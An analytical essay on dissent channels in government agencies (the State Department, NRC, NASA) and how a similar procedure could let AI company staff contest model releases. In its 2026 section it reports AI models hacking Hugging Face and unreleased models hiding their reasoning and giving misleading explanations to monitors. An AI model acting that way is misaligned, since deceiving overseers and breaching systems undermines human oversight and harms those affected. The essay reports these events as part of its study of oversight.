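The Congressional Research Service concluded that dissent messages "may rarely impact foreign policy", based on the few messages that are public. Most of those were leaked, and people rarely leak messages about minor matters, so the sample is heavily weighted towards disputes with presidents. It therefore probably understates how often the channel produces small changes.

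Bird's interviews partly correct for this, because his sources told him about obscure messages as well as famous ones. He still found only two successes, the Panama signs and the Geneva compromise, among many failures. His sample wasn't random either, but both sets of cases suggest that outright reversals are uncommon.

Berndt and Holzer argue that this is the wrong test. They say officials often work a dissenter's points into discussions already under way, adjust a policy or its timetable, or invite other people into the debate. Leaders who rejected a strong dissent have sometimes thought differently about the same problem years later. They add that recent dissents have led to new policies, but those dissents are still classified.

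This is plausible, and Holzer was in a good position to know, but she and Berndt don't trace any policy back to a particular message. They describe some early dissents as prescient, for example on Mobutu's regime in Zaire, but a dissent can be right without having influence. An officer in Poland predicted that the Polish government was about to impose martial law, and it did so before the department had answered him.

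Historians could test the claim of delayed influence on the older messages that the department declassified in 2018. For each recommendation, they could read the reply and search later policy papers for the same argument and any mention of its source. Until somebody does this, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis backed mainly by insiders' recollections.

The cases give some idea of what helps. A country desk officer told Bird that he didn't read embassy cables when he was busy, but that action memos, on which a senior official had to tick yes or no, did make a difference. Rubin, who helped write a dissent on Bosnia in the 1990s, advises staff to stick to what they know and make specific suggestions. The Panama and Geneva dissenters both did so, and officials could accept their suggestions without repudiating a president.

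### The case that official dissent contains opposition

Some critics think the channel benefits the people in charge. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and the White House until 1966, described dissent having this effect during the Vietnam War, several years before the channel existed. In a 1968 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote of the "domestication" of dissenters. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, regularly argued against escalating the war, and his colleagues came to treat him as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball felt he had done his duty and the others felt they had heard the opposing case, but the war continued.

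Thomson also described an "effectiveness trap". An official keeps quiet about one decision to preserve his influence for a more important one, then does the same the next time, and so never finds the right moment to object or resign.

Hannah Gurman similarly criticizes the Dissent Channel for keeping diplomats from repudiating policy in public. An essay in The Foreign Service Journal argues more sharply that the channel had little effect on foreign policy, and that this failure reflects its success at quelling dissent in a way the public could support.

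The evidence about the motives for creating the State Department's channel is fairly strong. *The History of the State Department's Dissent Channel*, in The Nation, reports that Nixon talked privately about punishing disloyal diplomats, but his administration instead set up an official outlet for them. In November 1971 *The New York Times* suggested that the department wanted the channel to curb leaks. In 1984 a working group in the department's Open Forum complained of a widespread belief that the channel was just a way to release pressure, and it claimed that neither the Secretary nor the Under Secretary saw the messages.

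The evidence that containment succeeded is much weaker. Staff leaked the Bosnia, Syria and travel ban messages and several of those on Gaza. Three officers who dissented over Iraq (Ann Wright, John Brady Kiesling and John H. Brown) also resigned over the war. Without the channel, other officers might have gone public instead of writing a quiet memo, but outsiders cannot identify them.

Dissents sent through the channel are also harder to discount than Ball's were. Everyone knew what Ball would say before he said it, but the Secretary receives only a few dissents a year, mostly from people he has never heard from. A channel can still give leaders an excuse, because a Secretary who has sent a polite reply can say that he listened, and the dissenter can't publish her side of the exchange.

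### Hirschman on leaving and speaking up

Members of a failing organisation can leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the best-known account of this choice. Loyalty makes members slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. But voice is usually more effective if the organisation believes the speaker might leave.

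Hirschman used Thomson's account of Vietnam policymaking to show how an organisation can weaken dissent while appearing to welcome it. The official dissenter is allowed to speak because he remains a member of the team. In return, he gives up his strongest leverage, the threat to resign in protest, and his objections become predictable.

Leaving also protects a person less when the organisation affects everyone. A customer can escape a bad bank by closing her account, but a diplomat who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it, and a researcher who leaves an AI company is no safer from its models than before. She may be less safe if she was one of the people who would have argued for caution. This is a good reason to hesitate before leaving, but the same reasoning keeps people in Thomson's trap.

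The record gives very little reason to expect a formal dissent to reverse a policy to which the head of the organisation is publicly committed, so a person deciding whether to stay shouldn't do so in that hope. Staying makes more sense if she can influence how the organisation carries out the policy, or if somebody senior already half agrees with her. It helps to write down in advance what change she hopes for and by when, because otherwise she can keep putting off leaving on the grounds that she might be useful at the next meeting.

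Someone considering dissent should think about what the job will require if the objection is rejected. Holzer tells dissenters to be ready to implement the policy anyway or choose another path, such as reassignment or resignation. An officer might be able to move from the Iraq desk to a consulate in Peru, but a company with one main product may not offer a comparable move.

The value of leaving a record depends on who can see it and when. The State Department waited at least 35 years before releasing the older messages. Purcell got a better result from the Foreign Service Grievance Board. He took early retirement at the end of 1977, and in 1978 the board found that the embassy had penalised him for using the channel and ordered the poor evaluations removed from his file. It could not put reprimands in the ambassadors' files because they were political appointees and had no files.

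### What outsiders know about reports at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published how many safety concerns staff raise through their formal procedures or what comes of them. In August 2024 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) released a letter asking OpenAI to say within two weeks how many reports its hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what the outcomes were and whether the company had disciplined anyone who reported. No such figures seem to have become public since.

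Staff could be reporting concerns through these procedures every week, and the companies could be fixing most of the problems or ignoring them. Even if the companies published the total number of reports, it would be as ambiguous as the State Department's. Outcomes would be more informative, particularly the number of cases in which a company delayed or changed something because of a report.

#### The GPT-4 test in India

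One concern that did reach OpenAI's directors seems to have arrived by accident. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI's safety board, an internal body that reviewed releases, hadn't approved the model. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, describes what happened next in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked about the breach, which the executives hadn't mentioned in the meeting.

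This episode shows that directors could sit through a meeting without learning that a safety approval had been skipped, until an employee happened to mention it. It doesn't show that staff preferred raising concerns in the hallway to using a formal channel, because OpenAI's hotline didn't exist then.

The warning came too late to stop the test, so it mainly changed what people knew. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The India test may have added to their distrust, but Warren's office doesn't claim that it caused the dismissal, and the directors had other complaints. Microsoft denied that the test had happened until a former OpenAI employee reported it and the press followed up. Their reports made the public record more accurate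 a year and a half after the event.

### Staff pressure in 2026

Most of the publicly known dissent at AI companies in 2026 took place outside formal procedures, in letters, chats and meetings. On 28 July, staff from several companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,100 people signed it, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

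Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

This makes the 2026 statement very different from the Cambodia letter of 1970, whose signers told their own leaders to change course. The 2026 signers, who included some of their companies' leaders, asked a government to make a slowdown possible. A junior engineer could sign without much fear, since her chief executive or chief scientist had also signed. But the statement didn't commit any company to slow down, so an engineer who thought her employer should pause at once couldn't use it to hold the company to a pause.

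Staff made stronger demands in private. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to nine people cited by The Irish Times. Many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, colleagues wrote in a group chat that he had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Staff then appealed directly to executives for a pause.

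That week Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed. The idea fits Hirschman's argument, since a company that can ignore one engineer's threat to quit would struggle to ignore the same threat from fifty. But the group was new, and there was no evidence yet that it had changed a decision.

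Executives responded within days. Altman told staff at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Altman agreed. Altman also said that day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, KJZZ reported.

The staff probably deserve some of the credit. The timing fits, and executives knew that people they badly wanted to keep were upset. But Amodei had already signed the July statement and had been calling for regulation before that. OpenAI also had to account for its own models' hacking, and Congress was paying attention. Neither company said that a particular employee's argument had persuaded it. Altman's offer to slow down depended on his rivals doing the same, and both companies feared that an agreement between them might break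 antitrust law.

The promise of more access for evaluators was more concrete, but its value to staff soon became doubtful. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired Wang, Korbak and Balesni. Balesni said he feared the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, despite its stated commitment to outside evaluation.

The disagreement inside the companies continued into late autumn. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to the people monitoring them, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Tom's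 Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful* reported that staff also thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The two dozen anonymous sources may have gone to Axios because their managers wouldn't listen, or they may have raised the same points internally and wanted public pressure as well. There are enough of them to show that the worry wasn't confined to one unhappy team, but they aren't a random sample of staff, so we can't infer how many of their colleagues shared it.

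OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If OpenAI adopted its requirements because employees objected, that would be a clear case of dissent changing how a company carries out its plans. It could also have been responding to the summer's hacks or to lawmakers' threats to act. To identify the cause, researchers would need to know when staff raised their concerns and what reasons executives recorded for the change.

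## Whether a government-style dissent channel would work at an AI company

An AI company could give its staff a formal way to disagree with safety decisions and require named leaders to read each message and answer it in writing by a deadline. Channels for reporting noncompliance don't cover such disagreements. OpenAI's policy does cover them, but staff aren't guaranteed an answer to their arguments.

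The Dissent Channel is the obvious model, but the comparison is awkward because foreign policy disputes are harder to settle by testing than technical ones. An engineer who thinks a safeguard fails can often show it failing, whereas no test could have shown whether Henry Kissinger's Cyprus policy was wrong. POGO found that some federal agencies only make sure their leaders hear a dissent, while others investigate the issue and reach a conclusion. Most of the agencies that investigate deal with technical disputes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, and the space agency NASA both have procedures for technical dissent.

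### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence process, an employee can object to a draft document before the agency settles its position. The Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) programme covers objections to positions the agency has already adopted. At an AI company, an objection to a model awaiting release would resemble a non-concurrence, and one to a model already on sale would resemble a DPO.

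The DPO rules that the NRC (2023) approved in July of that year work like this:

1. An employee or contractor files a form giving the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejects it, and some alternatives. She should normally have tried informal discussion first.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to settle the matter informally.
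3. The agency takes up to 10 days to appoint a panel, normally of three people. One comes from a list of names that the employee can supply. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her, investigates, and reports within 75 days.
5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, issues a written decision with reasons within 30 days. The panel's advice doesn't bind him.
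6. An employee can appeal within 15 days to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency aims to decide appeals within 77 days. Contractors can't appeal.

The time limits are goals that managers can extend. They add up to 135 business days, a little over six months, for a first decision, and an appeal could bring the total to ten and a half months.

When a case closes, the employee can ask managers to consider publishing the file, with her name removed if she prefers. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can file one on an employee's behalf and relay questions to her without revealing who she is.

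Few people use the programme. Staff filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency issued 24 decisions, according to the NRC (2014). More recently, the two procedures together have produced about ten or fewer cases a year.

The NRC's two dissent procedures have also been slow. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both for the agency and collected more than 400 concerns about them from staff, managers and outsiders. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay, but the agency had nothing that could confirm or refute the others, such as doubts about the reviewers' independence.

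In March 2026 the NRC cut its goal for finishing DPOs from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. It also set a goal of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences, which had taken 59. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency now ranks each case by its importance to safety, checks whether it has already answered the same point, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days.

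Two cases are too few to show that a fast review catches what a slow one would have. Congress and the President were also pressing the NRC to become more efficient, so the new goals reflect politics as well as experience. Still, much of the old delay came from people fitting reviews around their normal jobs, and an AI company could avoid that delay the same way.

### How NASA handles dissent

NASA's dissent procedure followed the breakup of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, which killed its crew of seven. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers had tried to get images of a wing they feared was damaged, but managers stopped the request. NASA (2013) traces both its protection of dissenting opinions and its system of technical authorities to the accident investigation. Technical authorities are officials responsible for engineering, safety or health who report to the head of NASA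 through a separate chain of command from the managers running a mission.

NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. The technical authorities guide the dissent up through successive levels, to the head of the agency if necessary. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which explain the 2007 version of the rules, say that when people in separate chains of command disagree, the dispute rises one level in each chain.

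Under those rules, mission managers had to follow a technical authority's instructions about its own requirements. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* list requesting a higher-level review as one of the managers' options. So a manager who wanted to override a specialist sometimes had to appeal to a higher level. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the employee who objects has to escalate the matter.

NASA doesn't seem to measure how well its procedure works. When Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations, the only measure he listed for NASA was a set of questions in its safety culture surveys.

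### The argument for a company channel

The case for a similar procedure at an AI company has four premises:

1. Staff know things about a model's dangers that leaders don't.
2. Normal channels sometimes stop that knowledge from reaching leaders.
3. A duty to reply makes leaders consider it.
4. Protection from reprisal makes staff willing to use the procedure.

If all four are true, leaders will make some safety decisions with better information than they have now.

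**Staff knowledge.** The people who test a model know details that executives don't, and OpenAI's directors once left a meeting without learning about an unapproved test in India. But many serious disputes aren't about missing facts. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes one at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The reactor's licence let it run for only 10 days with one generator, so the owner asked to run it for up to 21 days, then up to 62. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the requests, and staff filed differing professional opinions (DPOs) against the approval.

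The NRC's managers knew that a generator had exploded, since that was the reason for the request. The dispute was presumably about how much danger the explosion added. Similarly, AI company staff who wanted a pause in 2026 and executives who didn't were mostly looking at the same incidents. In such cases a dissent channel can make leaders give reasons, but they may not learn anything new from it.

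OpenAI gives the best argument for relying on normal channels, which is that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. The argument has considerable merit, since a director reading a two-page memo may not know that the test behind it was faulty.

The NRC also expects people to talk informally first, and it settles the vast majority of its decisions without a formal dispute. Reviewers need context to judge a concern, so the review should include experts, as it does at the NRC. But that need doesn't justify letting colleagues who have already rejected the concern make the final decision, since they may share a mistaken assumption or want to meet a launch date. OpenAI lets staff go to Compliance instead of the normal channels, which shows it accepts that those channels can fail.

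Nobody knows how often they fail. Harrison observed that even the NRC can't count the disagreements its staff resolve informally.

**The duty to reply.** An official can meet a duty to reply by sending a polite paragraph that someone else wrote. The NRC makes this harder by having the panel and the dissenter agree on a summary of the issues before the panel investigates, so that the reply has to address the concern she raised. The final decision must contain enough detail for an independent reader to understand the reasons. At the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, according to Harrison, a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

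These rules make an empty reply easier to spot, but they don't ensure that any decision changes. POGO found few public success stories among federal dissent channels. The people Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a decent reason for an employer to have a dissent channel, but a channel that never changes a decision doesn't make a reactor or an AI model safer.

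Legal protection doesn't remove employees' fear of reprisal. In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that 15% of its employees would be unwilling to use its differing professional opinion process. A later internal study, released with redactions in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal may keep staff from raising concerns, though the data didn't conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive.

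Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reads the same study much more harshly. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the agency, and he points out that only 68% of staff in a 2015 survey said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. He also obtained redacted results showing that every DPO author who answered a 2016 survey reported negative consequences, though he acknowledges that this could be one person. The survey of all staff is stronger evidence. It suggests that fear of retaliation is common even among federal employees who can turn to an inspector general, a grievance procedure and a whistleblower law, and it would probably be more common at an AI company with weaker protection.

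The argument is therefore strongest for a specific technical concern that leaders haven't properly examined. It is much weaker for a dispute about how much risk the company should accept, because a better-informed chief executive might still make the same choice.

### Why a government procedure might fail at a company

Federal employees are generally harder to fire than company staff, and the people who review their dissents don't get richer by rejecting them. An NRC panel member earns the same salary whether or not a reactor restarts. At an AI company, the reviewers probably own shares that could rise in value after a successful release.

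NASA is closer to an AI company in this respect, because it runs its own missions and suffers when they are late. It dealt with the conflict between safety and schedule by taking its technical authorities out of the mission managers' chain of command. A company could do the same, but its safety staff would still own shares unless it paid them differently. It could also appoint some outside reviewers.

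Diplomats owe a president a kind of obedience that engineers don't owe a chief executive. Voters chose the president and can remove him, so an official who blocks a lawful policy is putting her judgement above theirs. A chief executive gets his authority from the company's board and owners, and most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no say in choosing either. So an engineer has a better claim than a diplomat to have someone outside the organisation hear the dispute, but nobody elected her either, so she isn't entitled to decide it herself.

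A company that holds back a model for two weeks can lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. Transformer says executives are right to fear that whistleblowing rights could make their companies unmanageable or give staff cover for releasing trade secrets. The government record is reassuring on the first point, because the NRC received two or three DPOs a year without becoming unmanageable. But AI staff may be more willing to object, and they would use a procedure more if it could delay a launch.

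At the NRC, as at the State Department, officials can be asked to answer a dissent against their own decision, because the case normally goes to the head of the office responsible. The NRC reduces this problem by having a panel of independent colleagues report on the dissent before the office head responds and gives reasons.

If an AI company adopted the State Department's limit of 60 working days, an engineer who objected three weeks before a release might not get an answer until customers had been using the model for two months. The NRC's 2023 goals allowed even more time. Palo Verde's owner received a permission that lasted 62 days. Under those goals, a decision on a DPO filed the day the permission was granted could have come four months after it expired.

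### One design for a disputed release

The procedure can work despite these problems if a company designs it around its own decisions. Suppose a company plans to release a model in 15 working days. An engineer believes the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail in very long conversations. The company ran every test its policy requires, but none used conversations that long. Her manager has listened to her and disagrees.

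The timetable below is an illustration, with roughly the speed that the NRC now wants for its own cases.

| Working day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer files her dissent. The chief executive, the head of safety and the chair of the board's safety committee receive copies |
| 2 | Two people from outside the product team finish screening it |
| 3 | The company appoints a panel of three |
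| 8 | The panel reports |
| 10 | The executive who approved the release replies in writing |
| 12 | The engineer's last chance to appeal |
| 15 | The board's safety committee decides the appeal |

#### Who receives it

The engineer's message goes directly to the chief executive and a director, so nobody in Compliance or her own management can keep it from them. If she wants to hide her name, a trusted manager can file for her, as at the NRC. This protects her identity less than an anonymous hotline would, but the panel can question her through the manager without waiting for her to check a website.

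The company could reduce the number of messages by accepting only serious ones. According to Harrison, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic organisation limits its non-concurrence procedure to serious operational or legal concerns and substantive flaws in the process. Senior NRC managers rejected such limits and preferred to spend less effort on less important cases. The NRC's approach suits an AI company better, because an engineer may not know how serious a problem is until somebody investigates.

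If the dispute is about whether a flaw is dangerous, a screener who ranks the flaw as minor has decided the case before the panel meets. Screeners should therefore assume that the dissenter's facts are correct and ask how bad the consequences could be. If they reject her dissent, they should tell her why in writing.

Frivolous dissents would take less staff time than executives might fear. If staff filed 50 dissents a year and two screeners each spent half a day on every one, screening would take 50 working days. Sending ten of the cases to three-person panels for five days each would add 150. The total is about one full-time employee's year, although some of that time would come from the company's busiest experts.

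#### Whether the release waits

The State Department already holds some decisions until an objection has been considered. Under its *Action and Clearance Procedures* (2023), if an office with a substantial interest in a proposal dissents and the two sides cannot agree, the proposal and the dissent must go together to someone senior to both offices for a decision. This right does not extend to diplomats who write through the Dissent Channel.

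In this design, the release waits for the written reply on day 10 unless the screeners find that no severe harm is at stake. The engineer filed early, so the company loses no time. If she had filed the day before the release, the release would have been nine working days late. To discourage last-minute dissents, the company should show staff the safety evidence at least 10 working days before a release. This also stops executives from leaving staff too little time to object.

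The Nuclear Regulatory Commission won't reconsider an issue it has already dealt with unless there is significant new information. An AI company could apply the same rule to each release, and different objections to the same release should go to one panel. Otherwise, a determined group could block a release by filing one dissent after another.

The process also needs an exception for emergencies, such as an update that fixes a security hole. The State Department lets officials skip normal clearance in an emergency if they promptly tell the offices they left out. A chief executive could have a similar power, as long as he tells the board the same day and a rival's launch doesn't count as an emergency. Even so, he would sometimes be tempted to stretch the definition.

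Waiting until public release may be too late. Transformer notes that many catastrophic risks could appear well before then, while a company is using a model internally. The same hold should also apply when executives approve a powerful model for wide internal use. Researchers would lose some working time, and the company would need a clear approval step that staff could anticipate.

#### Who investigates and who replies

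The panel has one member from a list the engineer supplies, one company expert who didn't work on the release, and one outside evaluator who owns no shares. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, and the written procedure specifies what staff may show the evaluator. After the dispute over Korbak's dealings with METR, employees would have good reason to want that in writing.

An outsider on the panel makes leaks slightly more likely and needs time to learn how the model works. But a panel made up entirely of shareholders would have a financial interest in finding the model safe.

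Five days may be enough to run the missing test on long conversations. If it isn't, the panel can answer the narrower question of whether the company should release the model before somebody has run the test. Without that option, a short deadline would favour whichever side benefits from not having the result.

The executive who approved the release writes the reply so that he has to defend his decision, although a neutral person might be fairer. He must respond to each of the panel's findings and give his reasons for rejecting any recommendation. He can still release the model, because the panel has no veto. A veto would take responsibility away from the people the board appointed to run the company. The board can replace them if they often overrule good advice.

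#### Who hears an appeal

An appeal goes to the board's safety committee rather than the chief executive, who may have approved the release or promised it to investors. The NRC tells people who appeal to focus on technical flaws in the decision and doesn't let them add new issues. With the same limits, directors could work mainly from the dissent, the panel's report and the reply. Any one director could extend the hold to day 15 while the committee decides.

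This would involve directors in a management decision at short notice, and three days isn't long for people with other jobs. They would still know more than directors who hear about a dispute in a quarterly update, after the model has been on sale for weeks.

#### What the board and regulator see

The committee receives the complete file even if nobody appeals. The NRC offers a precedent. When its staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, they enclosed a colleague's non-concurrence and the manager's response to it. The enclosure was not public, but the commissioners could read the objection itself before they voted.

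A regulator would receive the file whenever the company released a model against the panel's advice, plus yearly figures on how many dissents staff filed and what came of them. Sending it every file would be more open, but officials would have to sort through disputes the company had already resolved. The company's lawyers would worry most about this part of the design, because a written warning from its own panel would be damaging evidence if the model later hurt someone. Panel members might soften their language as a result. A company could also drop a voluntary promise to send these files, so regulators could rely on receiving them only if a law required it.

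Staff should be able to read a short account of each closed case. Harrison reports that the Food and Drug Administration's survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. On a small team, colleagues might work out from the account who raised the concern, so that person should see it first and be able to ask for changes.

#### What happens to the engineer

For a year after the engineer files a dissent, the company can't dismiss her or cut her equity without the safety committee's approval. The committee can read the relevant messages and ask how the company treated other employees who did the same thing. An employee who expects a bad review might file a dissent to gain this protection, but the committee could approve a justified dismissal in a few days. The NRC similarly lets managers continue personnel actions unrelated to a dissent.

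If she loses, the NRC's rule would require her to carry out any work she is given on the release. A company could let her move to another project instead. The company would lose her help on the model whose weaknesses she may understand best, but she wouldn't have to choose between working on the release and resigning.
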